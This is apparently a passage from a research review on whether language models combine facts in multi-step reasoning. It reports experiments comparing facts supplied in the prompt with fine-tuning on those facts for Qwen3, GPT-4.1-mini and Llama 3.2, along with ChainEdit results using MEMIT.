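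1. Split the question into the facts it requires, about four on average for Wikidata, and ask the model about each one ten times. The model counts as knowing a fact if the right answer is its most frequent one.
2. Ask the full question, first with no help and then after supplying the facts that the model didn't know.

The researchers supplied the missing facts in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on them. The next table shows the percentage of Wikidata questions where the model's final answer was right and its written reasoning contained every required fact.

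| Model | No facts supplied | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

For Qwen3 8B, the questions and the missing facts are the same in every column. The model could combine the facts when they were in the prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning reflects the fine-tuning more than its ability to reason from one fact to the next. The fine-tuning result alone would look like evidence that the model can't connect facts.

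The scores on full questions don't show whether fine-tuning taught the model the separate facts. If it didn't, the model had no new facts to use in answering the full questions. RippleEdits avoids this problem by excluding failed edits.

Llama 3.2 11B, by contrast, hardly improved even with the facts in its prompt, so a weak editing method can't explain its failures. Feng and colleagues attribute such failures both to models not using the facts and to faulty reasoning with the facts they do use. Oddly, the same help greatly improved a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so the prompt's format may have played some part.

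Reasoning was a clearer obstacle in programming. When the prompt included the correct use of each software function, GPT-4.1-mini improved only from 35.9% to 36.8%. With the same kind of help, o4-mini included all the required facts in 77.0% of its solutions, but only 40.6% of all its solutions both included them and worked. Irrelevant facts can also lower accuracy. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions at once, Qwen3 8B fell from 77.7% to 51.5%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%.

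None of this proves that the facts a model learned in ordinary training are connected. A model could be good at combining facts given in the prompt but still store each of its own facts separately. *ChainEdit* is consistent with that possibility. Dong and colleagues used rules from Wikidata to work out what follows from an edit, asked the model for any linking facts, and then edited the consequences as well. For instance, if the edit changes the US president, the method also changes the first lady. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, logical generalization rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

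The model could thus hold the consequences once the method wrote them in individually. This would happen if the model stores each fact separately, as the experiments on reversed facts also suggested. But it would also happen if the facts were connected and MEMIT's edits were too narrow to use the connections. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would need an edit that changes a fact as thoroughly as ordinary training does, without training text that states the consequences.
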